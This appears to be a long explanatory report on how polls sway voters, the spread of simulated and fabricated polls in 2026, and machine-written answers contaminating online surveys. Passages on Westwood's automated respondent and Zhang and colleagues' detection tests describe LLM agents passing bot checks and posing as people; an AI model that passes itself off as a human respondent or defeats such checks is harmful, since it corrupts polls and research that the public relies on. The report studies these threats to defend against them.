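In these experiments, participants saw a poll on an issue only once. But voters who see many polls and election results might learn to recognise a biased pollster. Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues tested this with 375 students at universities in Southampton, Newcastle and York (*Can biased polls distort electoral results?*, 2023).

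Fifteen students at a time voted in a series of elections between two candidates, J and K. Each student had a position from 1 (left) to 15 (right), with J at position 6 and K at 10. Each candidate also had a quality score drawn at random from 1 to 120. If a candidate won, each student earned

100 − 5 × (distance from the candidate's position) + (candidate's quality)

points, which the researchers converted into money. Only seven of the fifteen knew the quality scores. The other eight had to infer them from five polls of four students each, held before every election. If students close to J said they would vote for K, K was probably much better.

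In the biased sessions, the researchers showed students only the two polls most favourable to K, but did not falsify any poll. The sessions consisted of three practice elections and fifteen paid ones, and students learned the result each time. The vote shares in the table are calculated from the total votes.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls shown in the comparison sessions | All five | Two at random | All five |
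| Students in biased sessions knew how the polls were chosen | No | No | Yes |
| K's vote share, comparison sessions (%) | 59.1 | 60.5 | 59.4 |
| K's vote share, biased sessions (%) | 75.0 | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| Elections K won, comparison sessions (%) | 60 | 62 | 57 |
| Elections K won, biased sessions (%) | 80 | 73 | 64 |

Boukouras and colleagues report average gains for candidate K of 16, 8.6 and 6.1 points. The effect persisted into the later elections, so experience did not clearly help. In the first experiment, the better candidate won every election in the comparison sessions but lost 12 of the 60 elections in the biased sessions.

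Telling students about the bias did not remove its effect on vote shares, though the difference in elections won was not significant in the third experiment. K's share in the biased sessions fell from 75.0 percent in the first experiment to 68.9 percent in the second, even though the rules were identical, so chance alone could produce a 6-point difference between groups of four sessions. The further drop to 65.5 percent with the warning is therefore weak evidence that the warning helped.

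The third experiment also shows how showing people a biased poll can make the poll look more accurate. The polls that students saw gave K an average of 74.5 percent. K received 59.4 percent in the comparison sessions, so the polls overstated K's normal support by about 15 points. But K received 65.5 percent in the biased sessions, so the polls appeared to be off by only 9 points. The students allowed for some of the bias and expected K to get 68.7 percent, but that was still too high.

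Voters outside the laboratory may also see a biased selection of polls. In a 2019 version of their paper, Boukouras and colleagues analysed how often Twitter users shared poll results posted by HuffPost Pollster and YouGov. The posts averaged 24 retweets. Each additional point for the British Labour Party was associated with about 7 more retweets, and each additional point for the Conservatives with 2.5 fewer. The researchers do not claim that the results caused the difference, and the data cannot show whether anyone changed their vote.

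Simulated polls could create a similar problem even if nobody selects them. Similar models tend to err in the same direction, and a voter who sees two of their polls agree may take the agreement as confirmation, just as the students took two favourable polls as evidence for K.

### Why people follow a majority, or refuse to

Some people respond to a poll because they want to belong to the winning side or avoid standing out. The informed students in Boukouras and colleagues' experiments help isolate this motive, because they knew which candidate would pay them more and had nothing to learn from the polls. In the first experiment, some of them voted for K even though they would have earned more from J. These votes made up 9 percent of all informed students' choices in the comparison sessions and 20 percent in the biased ones. In the third experiment, where students knew about the selection,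 the share was about 9 percent in both types of session. This suggests that people are less eager to join a majority when they know someone has exaggerated it, though the number of sessions was small.

Pressure from people in the same room may sway opinions much more than a published poll does. *The power of social influence* describes an early experiment by Crutchfield in which participants gave their opinions after learning how others had supposedly answered. Of 50 people who were told these answers, 58 percent agreed that society could suspend free speech when it felt threatened, compared with 19 percent of 40 people who were not told. The groups were small, but the difference of nearly 40 points is far larger than the effect of a published poll in any of the other experiments.

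People may also follow a majority because they think its members know something they don't. The uninformed students had good reason to, since a poll was indirect evidence of the candidates' quality. Following the majority is sensible if the poll is accurate and its respondents are well informed. A simulated poll adds no new respondents who know about the candidates, so a voter who learns from it is partly learning from the model's errors.

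In elections with three or more candidates, a poll can lead to tactical voting, in which people abandon a favourite who cannot win for an acceptable candidate who can. Boukouras and colleagues review laboratory experiments in which polls often helped voters coordinate in this way. Tactical voting probably does not explain most of Farjam's result. A tactical shift should be larger under majority rule, where a vote for an unpopular organisation is wasted, than under proportional representation, where it still counts. Farjam found no such difference.

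A poll can also affect turnout, because supporters of a side that appears certain to win or lose may decide that their vote makes no difference. The evidence for this is mixed. Boukouras and colleagues cite large field experiments in which Gerber and colleagues told people about selected polls to make a race look closer or less close. This changed people's beliefs about the race but had little effect on what they did.

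The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974 that polls could silence minorities. Her theory, called the spiral of silence, holds that people who think few others agree with them stop expressing their opinion because they fear isolation. Their side then looks even smaller, so more of its supporters fall silent. Farjam and Loxbo found that polls discouraged people with minority views from taking part, which fits the first step of this theory. The Norwegian experiment tracked several steps in a row and found no growing effect, but people answer online surveys in private, where they have little reason to fear isolation.

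The underdog effect works in the opposite direction, and *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* attributes it to sympathy for the losing side. Voters may also react against a poll they consider manipulative. Some colleagues of Boukouras and his co-authors predicted that students who knew about the bias would turn against K for this reason, but K still gained votes.

Several of these motives can operate at once, and their effects can partly cancel out. If a poll moves 4 percent of voters towards the leader and 3 percent towards the underdog, it has influenced 7 percent of voters, but the leader's share rises by only 1 point. An average effect near zero therefore does not mean that nobody responded.

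### When votes change and opinions do not

Suppose 1,000 people divide equally between two parties, and a poll puts party A ahead. If 50 of party B's supporters stay at home as a result, A wins 500 of the 950 votes, or 52.6 percent. A would get the same share if everyone voted and 26 people switched from B to A. A later survey of all 1,000 people would distinguish the two cases, because it would find an even split in the first and 52.6 percent support for A in the second.

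In real elections, it is often unclear whether voters switched sides or different people voted. Morton and colleagues studied French overseas territories where, until a change in the law, people voted after the mainland result was known. Farjam points out that the change also affected turnout, so either may have happened. In Farjam's own experiment, participants could abstain only by leaving without payment, and just two did. The 7 percent gain must therefore come almost entirely from people who chose a different organisation, though their underlying opinion of it may not have changed.

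The difference matters for the feedback loop because language models can learn from surveys, election results and public writing, and a response to a poll may appear in only some of these. The table shows where we would expect each response to appear if it occurred alone.

| Response to a poll | Election results | Private answers about policies and preferred parties | Public writing |
|---|---|---|---|
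| Joining the majority in public only | Little change | Little change | Changes |
| Concluding that the majority is right | Change | Change | Changes |
| Voting tactically | Change | Little change | Little change |
| Staying at home | Change | Little change | Little change |
| Keeping quiet about a minority view | Little change | Little change | Changes |
| Voting for the underdog out of sympathy | Change | May change | May change |

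A change in what people write publicly could make a later model's estimates of opinion less accurate, even if opinion stayed the same. If supporters of a policy stopped posting about it because a simulated poll made them feel isolated, later posts would show less support for the policy, and a model trained on them could underestimate that support. An anonymous survey of people would reveal the error if the supporters who had stopped posting were still willing to answer.

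### When a small lead becomes permanent

Most of these experiments measure a single reaction. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people choose between two options one after another, and each person can see how popular both options are so far. It investigates when the less appealing option can keep a lead it gained by luck.

The less appealing of two options can stay ahead permanently if the marginal majority effect, *M*, is larger than the difference in appeal, *d*. The marginal majority effect is the increase in an option's chance of being chosen when it goes from just behind to just ahead. The difference in appeal is the gap between the shares of people who would choose each option if the two were equally popular so far.

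For example, suppose that 45 percent of people choose option A and 55 percent choose option B when the two are tied, so *d* is 10 points. If *M* is 20 points, A's chance of being chosen rises from 35 percent when it is just behind to 55 percent when it is just ahead. Most people choose A once it is ahead, so it can keep its lead. If *M* is only 6 points, the chance rises from 42 to 48 percent. Fewer than half of people choose A even when it is ahead, so it will tend to fall behind again.

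Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, on political preferences, matters of fact and matters of taste. The less appealing option could keep its lead when *M* was larger than *d*, but otherwise the more appealing option generally overtook it. This helps to explain the Norwegian results. If we estimate *d* roughly from opinion without a poll, it was about 20 points for refugees and 80 for vaccination. A slight lead for the minority side could therefore have lasted only if it changed people's choices by an implausible amount.

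In a contest that divides people 51 to 49, however, *d* is only 2 points. A poll that misses by 2 points and names the wrong leader could therefore do more lasting damage than one that misses by 10 but gets the order right. Evidence from real elections also suggests that the order itself matters. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Pons and Tricaud of 22,557 French parliamentary and local elections, in which candidates' rankings influenced both tactical voting and bandwagon behaviour. Even candidates who had come a very close second struggled to catch up.

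The theory assumes that everyone sees a running total of earlier choices. Real voters see polls from different companies, talk to people they know and hear from the campaigns, all of which can correct a false impression of who is ahead.

### Polls labelled as AI-generated

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people saw a poll result labelled as AI-generated. The closest evidence is about labels on written arguments. In a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans, labelling arguments as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*).

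Labeling content as machine-generated could matter more for a poll than for an argument. A good argument for a policy is still good if a machine wrote it, but a poll influences people mainly because they believe that others really gave those answers. Someone who wants to join the majority has less reason to follow a simulated one. However, the students in Boukouras and colleagues' study knew exactly how the researchers had selected the polls and still voted for K more often. Readers may also miss the label, or forget it but remember the number.

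To test whether people respond differently to a poll result when they are told it is simulated, researchers could randomly divide them into three groups. One would see no figure, another would see a figure described as a survey of people, and the last would see the same figure described as a simulation. If an ordinary poll shifted votes by 7 points and the simulation label halved that effect, the researchers would need about 3,200 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if they asked people's opinions beforehand, as Rothschild and Malhotra did.

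## Simulated and fabricated polls in the news and in campaigns

Labeling a poll as simulated can change how people respond only if they see the label. In March 2026, the news site Axios reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the respondents were AI simulations. In August, a firm called Median Strategies admitted that it had made up three election polls, one of which the mayor of Los Angeles had already shared. Nothing in the reporting suggests that a language model produced those polls. The two cases show how unverified numbers spread, but they don't show that the numbers changed anyone's vote.

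### Aaru's maternal-health survey

Heartland Forward, a non-profit policy organisation in Arkansas, is campaigning to halve the rate at which American women die from pregnancy and childbirth. To find out what the public thought, it hired Aaru, a New York company whose AI agents each simulate one person. The first finding in Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) is that 88 percent of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem.

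The results sheet explained only in a closing note that Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". Heartland Forward (2026) presented the results as a national mandate in its press release of 19 March and mentioned a "simulation-based polling methodology" only in a closing section. Neither document named the language model or gave the number of simulated respondents.

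On the same day, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) quoted one finding from the survey, that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. Axios originally named Aaru without explaining what it does. After criticism, Axios described Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" and added an editor's note about the change. The sentence still refers to "a majority of people", so readers have to infer that Aaru interviewed no one.

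The correction also appeared only in that one article. Twelve days later, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated the 88 percent figure as the view of "Americans". It attributed the figure to Heartland Forward and mentioned neither Aaru nor simulation.

The missing label matters more for some findings than for others. In the results sheet, trust in physicians is 52.6 percent and trust in nurses is 52.1 percent, so Axios's "majority" was less than 3 points above half. Verasight's strongest simulation was off by 6.6 points on average, and an error half that size could erase the majority. The finding that 88 percent call the problem serious is safer, since it would still be a majority after a 20-point error.

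Some of the other figures are odd things to simulate because they concern personal experience. According to the results sheet, nearly 60 percent of respondents said that they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth, rising to 67.7 percent in rural areas. Simulated respondents have no pregnancies, relatives or friends to report on, so these percentages are a model's guesses about how common such experiences are. Ratto found that models can erase real group differences on this kind of question.

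In July, Heartland Forward's campaign paid for interviews with real voters. Axios' *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 1,001 registered voters in which 77 percent said that maternal health in America needed to improve. The share rose to 86 percent after the interviewers gave respondents information about the issue. The survey's question was worded too differently from Aaru's for the 77 percent to confirm or refute Aaru's 88 percent.

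### The polls that Median Strategies invented

Median Strategies published three supposed polls in August, on Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, Nevada's race for governor and the Los Angeles mayoral election. In the Los Angeles poll, Mayor Karen Bass led city councillor Nithya Raman by nearly 12 points. According to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’*, the document was three pages long and explained its methodology in one sentence.

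Bass posted the poll as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum". The California Post and local broadcasters reported it, and social media accounts that collect polls shared it. When a *Los Angeles Times* reporter asked how Median did its research, the firm withdrew all its polls and described them as a "short-term social experiment". CJR's *Service to the Country* (2026) recounts that *The Guardian* then traced the operation to Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate, who said he had wanted to see whether fake polls could spread that easily. The Post never issued a correction and instead replaced the article at the same web address with one about Median shutting down.

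In LAist's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor’s campaign*, a spokesperson explained that the Bass campaign's leaders had reviewed the memo that came with the poll and judged the poll legitimate because several news outlets had reported it. The outlets had no more evidence than the campaign did, and each new report made the poll look more reliable even though nobody had verified it.

Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* groups the case with deepfakes and other AI-generated content, but it offers no evidence that Prakash used AI to produce the numbers. A person could make up the 52 and 40 without AI. The difference between simulated and invented figures matters for the feedback loop because researchers can measure and sometimes correct a simulation's systematic error, while an invented figure can be whatever its author chooses.

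### What the fake polls changed

The clearest measurable reaction came from prediction markets, where people bet on events. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) examined trading on the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket. After Bass shared the poll, the price of a Kalshi contract paying a dollar if she won rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes. On Polymarket, about twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts in her favour six minutes after the post. A typical trade in that market that week had been under $10. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls drew little attention and had no visible effect on prices.

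A 2-cent rise means traders thought Bass's chances were about 2 points better. It is not evidence about voters. Median withdrew the poll more than two months before the election.

In Wisconsin, Median's poll showed Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, who then won the primary by half a point. Hong might have lost by more without the poll, but any effect it had would be impossible to separate from that of the genuine polls, which also had her ahead by double digits. A fabricated poll that resembles the others is less likely to arouse suspicion, but it also gives readers less reason to change their minds.

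Candidates and donors sometimes act on polls. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026), a republished *New York Times* article, gives two examples. Mandela Barnes left the Wisconsin race two weeks before the primary because Hong seemed certain to win. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills suspended a Senate campaign after donations dried up because of low poll numbers. Median cannot have caused either decision, because it set up its website around the time of the Wisconsin primary, after Barnes had withdrawn, and Mills had stopped in the spring. But the examples show how a wrong poll result could change which candidates voters get to choose from, even if it persuades no voters. Leonie Huddy, a political psychologist quoted by CJR, thinks the effect on donors may be one of the largest.

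### Checks that worked and checks that failed

The main professional aggregators excluded Median. *The New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne noticed that the firm had not disclosed who ran it. FiftyPlusOne's head of research, Mary Radcliffe, also asked where the firm had got its list of voters and who had contacted them. Median did not reply. Radcliffe told Peoples and colleagues that vetting firms by asking such questions was fallible, because a dishonest firm could have invented plausible answers.

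Wedgewood Polls admitted in October to fabricating its data. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data — and they copped to it*, describe how they had vetted the firm. They reviewed its methodology statement in detail and confirmed that one of the two people it named had worked in polling before. Wedgewood took money from donors for crowdfunded polls, and on 15 October it sent FiftyPlusOne raw survey data that also turned out to be fraudulent. Five days later, FiftyPlusOne asked it to comment on an investigation, and Wedgewood confessed in public.

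By then the *Times* had cited about 15 Wedgewood polls since June. Greene (2026) reports in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* that the newspaper's staff had asked who the pollsters were, how they drew their samples and who paid them. The newspaper removed the figures and published an editor's note. Roth Smith (2026) adds in *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* that Decision Desk HQ and Silver Bulletin, forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, had also included the numbers in their polling averages.

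A fake Wedgewood poll in June may have harmed Mallory McMorrow, who ran for the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan. The poll put her support in single digits (Jackson, 2026, *Michigan pollsters react to fake polling scandal*), and McMorrow called her campaign a victim of bogus polling (Antle, 2026, *New fake polling scandal riles Democrats ahead of midterm elections*). However, several other firms had also shown her far behind (Raw Story, 2026, *Ex-Senate hopeful erupts after pollster admits faking data*), so it is hard to tell what effect the fake poll had.

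Polls based on real interviews can also be dishonest. A pollster in Florida switched some respondents to a candidate they had not chosen because the first results "did not align with our read of the race", according to the *Times* article in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*.

Asking about staff and methods is a good way to catch people who have not prepared answers. It would also identify a simulated poll if the producer is open about the simulation, as Aaru was in its closing note. A firm that ran a simulation and claimed to have interviewed people would be harder to catch than Wedgewood, because a language model can supply thousands of individual records that look reasonably consistent.

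### Why simulated polls don't belong in an average

FiftyPlusOne had announced in the spring that it would exclude any poll with simulated respondents, however openly labelled. One of its reasons is that simulations share their errors. Suppose an aggregator averages *k* polls, each with a typical error of *σ*, and the errors of any two polls have a correlation of *ρ*. The typical error of the average is

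*σ* × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k*).

If ten polls have independent errors of 5 points, their average has an error of about 1.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error of 4.5 points, and adding a thousand more polls of the same kind would barely reduce it. Polls of real people also share some errors, as they did in the Wisconsin primary, but simulations that use similar models and the same past surveys are likely to share more. FiftyPlusOne cites a study from February 2026 in which every language model tested overestimated how favourably Americans viewed Kamala Harris.

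The second reason concerns how much weight a poll should get. An aggregator can give larger polls more weight because a larger random sample has a smaller sampling error. A simulated poll has no respondents, and therefore no respondent sampling error, and its producer can choose any sample size. If a poll of 500 people puts support for a policy at 50 percent and a simulation with 5,000 agents puts it at 57, weighting by size gives 56.4 percent, and the real interviews barely affect the result.

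The exclusion also covers polls that mix real and simulated respondents. In March, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 real online respondents, according to Silver Bulletin, so the agents made up 23 percent of the combined sample. If their answers were off by 15 points, they would move the result by 3.5 points. The margin of error, calculated in the usual way, would shrink from 5.1 to 4.4 points, even though the pollster had interviewed no more people. Even a co-founder of Electric Twin, which sells simulated audiences, did not think this approach very defensible.

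FiftyPlusOne's blanket rule also excludes polls that correct a simulation with new interviews, even though pollsters can calculate a valid margin of error for them. The loss is small for now, because in Wei and Zhu's tests the best language models made such samples less than 3 percent more informative on average. In return, the aggregator can apply the rule without inspecting anyone's software.

### What publishers should disclose

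AAPOR (2026), the professional association of American pollsters, condemned Median's fabrication and urged journalists to ask about methods, especially when a result is new or surprising. In *Reading the 2026 Polls*, Traugott (2026), a former AAPOR president, lists what to look for. The table applies this list to Heartland Forward's press release and results sheet.

| What a pollster should disclose | What Heartland Forward disclosed |
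|---|---|
| Sponsor | Heartland Forward |
| Population | Adults across the United States, with extra respondents in nine southern states |
| Sample design and size | 15 groups, but no number of simulated respondents |
| Weighting | Nothing |
| Mode of interviewing | Simulation by Aaru |
| Dates of fieldwork | Only the month of publication |
| Questionnaire | Not included |

Filling the gaps would help, but a list designed for interviews leaves out most of what determines a simulation's accuracy. Readers would also need to know which model Aaru used and when its training ended, what data went into the personas, and how well the same method had predicted real people's answers to similar questions. They would learn very little from the number of agents. Under AAPOR's code, Heartland Forward should not have called the results a poll.

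A simulated poll result needs a label right next to the number. Heartland Forward disclosed the simulation, and Axios eventually did too, but the Arkansas article still repeated the 88 percent figure without mentioning it. In a phrase such as "88 percent of simulated respondents," the label would be harder to separate from the figure than a note on the last page.

### The case for simulated voters

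Simulating voters is faster and cheaper than interviewing them, as the companies that sell simulations claim. Good interviews have become so expensive that some respected pollsters have given up on them. Scott Huffmon, who runs the Winthrop Poll in South Carolina, told the *Times* that his team had abandoned telephone interviews because "we just can't afford it". A local campaign may therefore have to choose between a simulation and no research.

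Simulated polls are fast enough for uses that ordinary polling cannot match. Prime Radiant, a British company, is developing simulated respondents for a mayoral campaign to suggest what volunteers could discuss on each street. The company says it can update the underlying model every day. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) points out that governments could also use a simulated audience to test budget proposals in private. Ministers often let a proposal leak to see how people react, then appear to make a U-turn when they drop it.

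Aaru also claims to be more accurate than polls. It says in its results sheet for Heartland Forward that, unlike polling, its method is not subject to bias, tired respondents or the influence of interviewers. Simulated respondents don't get tired, but the claim about bias is wrong, because researchers have found errors in every kind of silicon sample. Silver Bulletin reports that Aaru's final forecasts for the 2024 presidential election had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which she lost. Those races were close, so the misses alone are weak evidence about the method's accuracy, but they don't support Aaru's claim that it is more accurate than polls.

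Ben Warner, a co-founder of Electric Twin, argues more cautiously that polls and simulations are different tools and that simulations should not replace polls. His company combines several models and prompts with its clients' own data about their audience, and he argues that academics' failures with simpler methods don't show that this one fails. His point about academic prototypes is fair, but outsiders can judge a private method only if the company publishes forecasts in advance.

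Simulations seem especially attractive for studying people whom pollsters struggle to reach. Nate Silver gives the example of a young Black man who voted for Trump. A model might reasonably estimate such a voter's views from those of similar people, much as election forecasts already do. But if opinion in this group shifts, the model will miss the change until somebody interviews them. Silver therefore thinks that original interviews become more valuable as AI makes statistical inference cheaper. They give a campaign information that its rivals can't get from a model.

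### Testing messages in private

Most simulated opinion research is never published, so aggregators and journalists can't screen it. A party can show two versions of a message to simulated voters, use the one they prefer, and never mention the test. Aaru says its technology is "used to select candidates for office". Nobody outside the campaigns knows how common the use of simulated voters is. The Democratic pollster John Hagner told Silver Bulletin that if campaigns were using them, they were keeping it "incredibly quiet".

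*Fake Plastic Voters*, a paper by Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab and colleagues, proposes rules for simulated focus groups. Parties use focus groups, which are guided discussions among a few people, to hear voters explain their views in their own words. Novelli told Karpas that a party should first ask what the group is for. If the aim is to understand how people make sense of politics, he advises against simulation. Simulated voters don't provide the silences, embarrassment and body language of a real conversation, which are part of what the party is trying to learn.

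Whether to rely on simulated voters for a decision, such as which message to use, also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. They may be acceptable for internal brainstorming, where a party can still drop a bad idea, but not for deciding whether to enter an alliance with another party. Personas invented by a chatbot are the least reliable, because models reproduce average behaviour better than unusual views, and people with unusual views often influence others. Digital twins of real individuals are closer to real voters, but they raise legal problems and need a lot of computing power. Novelli prefers something in between, a simulated population that matches the real one statistically without copying any particular person.

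Comparing messages is also easier than measuring support, because an error that affects both versions equally cancels out. Errors don't cancel if the model misjudges one kind of message more than another, and there is some reason to expect this. Hagner had heard that early experiments could not make simulated respondents as racist, sexist or negative as real ones. A campaign that tested an attack advertisement on such respondents might misjudge how well it would work. Fintan Smith, who runs a British polling start-up, told Key that models may also fail to anticipate reactions to anything new.

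Suppose message B would win 3 points more support than message A, and a simulation's estimate of that difference has a typical error of 5 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the simulation will rank A above B about 27 percent of the time. Testing each message on 1,000 randomly chosen people would reduce that risk to about 9 percent, and a larger test would reduce it further. Adding simulated voters would not help, because the 5-point error comes from the model itself.

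Campaigns that rely on the same model can all make the same mistake. If ten campaigns each tested the two messages on their own 1,000 people per message, on average about one would choose the worse message. If all ten used the same simulation, there would be a 27 percent chance that they all chose the worse message. Parties that normally compete for voters by trying different arguments could then all drop the same argument.

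James He, whose company Artificial Societies simulates audiences for businesses, has a different reservation about using simulations in politics. He told Key that anyone who hopes to be effective in a democracy ought to talk to actual voters. A candidate who tests messages only on simulations may win votes without learning that people are angry or why.

A campaign learns little about how voters would have responded to a message it discards. If every party stops arguing for a policy because simulated voters disliked it, fewer people will hear the case for it, and support in genuine polls may stay low, making the simulation seem right. A campaign can guard against this by occasionally testing a rejected message on real voters, which costs far less than interviewing people about every idea.

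## Machine-written answers inside surveys of people

A campaign that pays for interviews with real voters may still get some of its answers from a language model. Many online surveys pay people for each questionnaire they complete, so participants have a reason to let a model answer for them. The pollster then publishes a mixture of human and machine answers as a measurement of opinion, without having chosen to simulate anyone.

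Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three ways machine-written answers can enter surveys of people. A person may ask a chatbot for help with some of the answers, or may give the survey link to an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, and let it answer everything. An agent may also hold an account with a survey company and take one survey after another with no human involved.

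### An automated respondent that passes the usual checks

The political scientist Sean Westwood built an automated respondent that answers surveys in character as an invented person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (*PNAS*, November 2025), Westwood reports that it made only 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at the questions researchers use to catch inattentive people and simple bots. Pollsters can therefore no longer take a coherent, attentive answer as proof that a human gave it.

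Automated respondents can bias a poll even if nobody intends it. Without political instructions, 56 percent of Westwood's automated respondents preferred the Democratic candidate for president in 2028 and 38 percent the Republican, a lead of 18 points. If they made up 6 percent of the sample in a poll of an evenly divided public, the Democrat would appear to lead by about 1 point. When Westwood told them to favour one party, at least 97 percent chose its candidate.

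Automated respondents can also distort experiments. In a replication of a study on whether people are more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy, the automated respondents usually guessed the hypothesis. Their support for an attack differed by 34 points between the two cases, compared with about 10 points among people in an earlier replication. An experiment on the bandwagon effect could go wrong in the same way if automated respondents guess that they are supposed to follow the poll.

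Rothschild and colleagues object that passing a quality check is much easier than joining a commercial panel and remaining there undetected, which Westwood did not test. Most of Westwood's trials generated answers without entering them on a survey website. Two of the critics have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, but their distinction is sound. Westwood doesn't claim that automated respondents dominate online panels.

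### How few answers could reverse a lead

Westwood also calculated how many added machine-written answers would have changed the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average. Adding between 10 and 52 answers would have changed which candidate was leading, and adding between 55 and 97 would have moved the result outside the margin of error.

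In an unweighted poll of 1,600 people, a candidate with a two-point lead has 32 more supporters than the other candidate (0.02 × 1,600). Adding 32 answers for the trailing candidate produces a tie, and a 33rd reverses the lead. Those 33 answers would make up about 2 percent of the enlarged sample.

Moving the result outside the margin of error takes more added answers. A single candidate's share in this poll has a margin of about 2.5 points, and the trailing side would need about 73 added answers to lead by that much, which is within Westwood's range. But the margin for the gap between two candidates is about twice as wide, and exceeding it would take roughly 115.

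Weighting can make each added answer count for more or less. In the example below, an age group makes up 20 percent of the public and splits evenly between the candidates. All the added respondents claim to belong to this group, and the pollster then weights it back to 20 percent. The added respondents must make up more than a tenth of the group to reverse the two-point lead.

| Real respondents in the group | Added answers needed |
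|---|---|
| 160 (under-represented) | 18 |
| 320 (in proportion) | 36 |
| 480 (over-represented) | 54 |

Weighting limits a group's total influence on a poll, but it makes the poll more vulnerable to false answers in groups that pollsters struggle to reach. Weighting by party can offset some of the shift these answers cause if the added respondents all claim to support the party they favour. The added respondents in Westwood's study did not all do so, because they kept the party they had been assigned.

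Reversing a two-point lead is easy, however, since chance alone would put the wrong candidate ahead in about one in five polls of this size. Deliberate contamination is more serious than chance error because it can push several polls the same way, so averaging them doesn't cancel it out. Westwood estimates that adding fewer than 30 answers to each of five polls in a set of ten could make a narrow lead look like a tie. With 1,500 people per poll, this would move the average lead by about 1 point. Subjects with only one or two polls may have no average to dilute the error.

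### How common machine answers are

The most careful estimate comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people surveyed in person, and kept the five that people rarely failed but common AI agents often failed. Of these people, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five. The researchers then ran the survey on seven online services, with 76 to 205 respondents on each. The failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. At Verasight, whose panel supplied the human answers for the THESEUS test, it was 8.6 percent, or 9 of 105 respondents.

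These rates may be too high, since people at home can fail a test by pasting text or looking up an answer. They may also be too low if the best agents passed. The tests caught every fully autonomous agent whose designer did not know the tests in advance, but never caught an agent whose designer did. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants received $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, find this gap only mildly reassuring because agents are quickly getting cheaper. The cost would have to fall by 84 percent to match the payment.

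Other studies report different numbers, partly because they measure different things. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for any open-ended answer that a chatbot had helped to write. They surveyed 250 people in summer 2025 and found no sign of browser agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that used a detection tool outsiders cannot examine.

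| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents suspected of using a chatbot for an open-ended answer | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |
| Study funded by Prolific | Responses flagged as probably not human | About 16% | Under 1% (12 companies combined) |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five tests | 41% | 6 to 20% (six services) |

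All three found many more suspicious answers on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. For most other services, the evidence doesn't suggest that machines write most of the answers, but 6 percent is three times the 2 percent in the example above. Those answers would reverse the lead only if they strongly favoured the trailing candidate.

Suspicious data can also have human causes. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues (2026) accept that the response patterns they had taken as signs of bots in a Prolific dataset were not enough to establish that bots were responsible. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes an international trade in survey-taking and says an apparent bot may be a person abroad who speaks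 little English.

Machine answers can change a result even on a topic unrelated to elections. When Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among the people surveyed in person. Without the suspicious responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference was not significant. This case is extreme because people who use AI to answer surveys are likely to have an unusual view of the practice.

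### Removing bogus respondents

Online surveys had a problem with dishonest answers before language models became common. Bogus respondents make no effort to answer truthfully and try to finish as many surveys as possible for the rewards. They mainly affect opt-in surveys, which people can sign up for themselves.

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) compared three ways of removing such respondents. Pew Research Center surveyed an opt-in sample of 11,114 American adults shortly after the 2024 election. First, Pew included trap questions about things that almost certainly never happened, such as a visit to the International Space Station (10 percent said yes). Second, it used an automated service to screen people before the survey, but kept those who failed for comparison. Third, it asked for names and addresses and looked for them in a voter file, a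 commercial database of registered voters. Pew then removed the people each method had flagged and reweighted the remaining sample.

| | No removal | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed (%) | 0 | 18 | 48 | 64 |
| "Yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions (%) | 7 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Unsuitable open-ended answers (%) | 12 | 7 | 5 | About 12 |
| Average advantage of the answer listed first (points) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
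| Harris's lead over Trump (points) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

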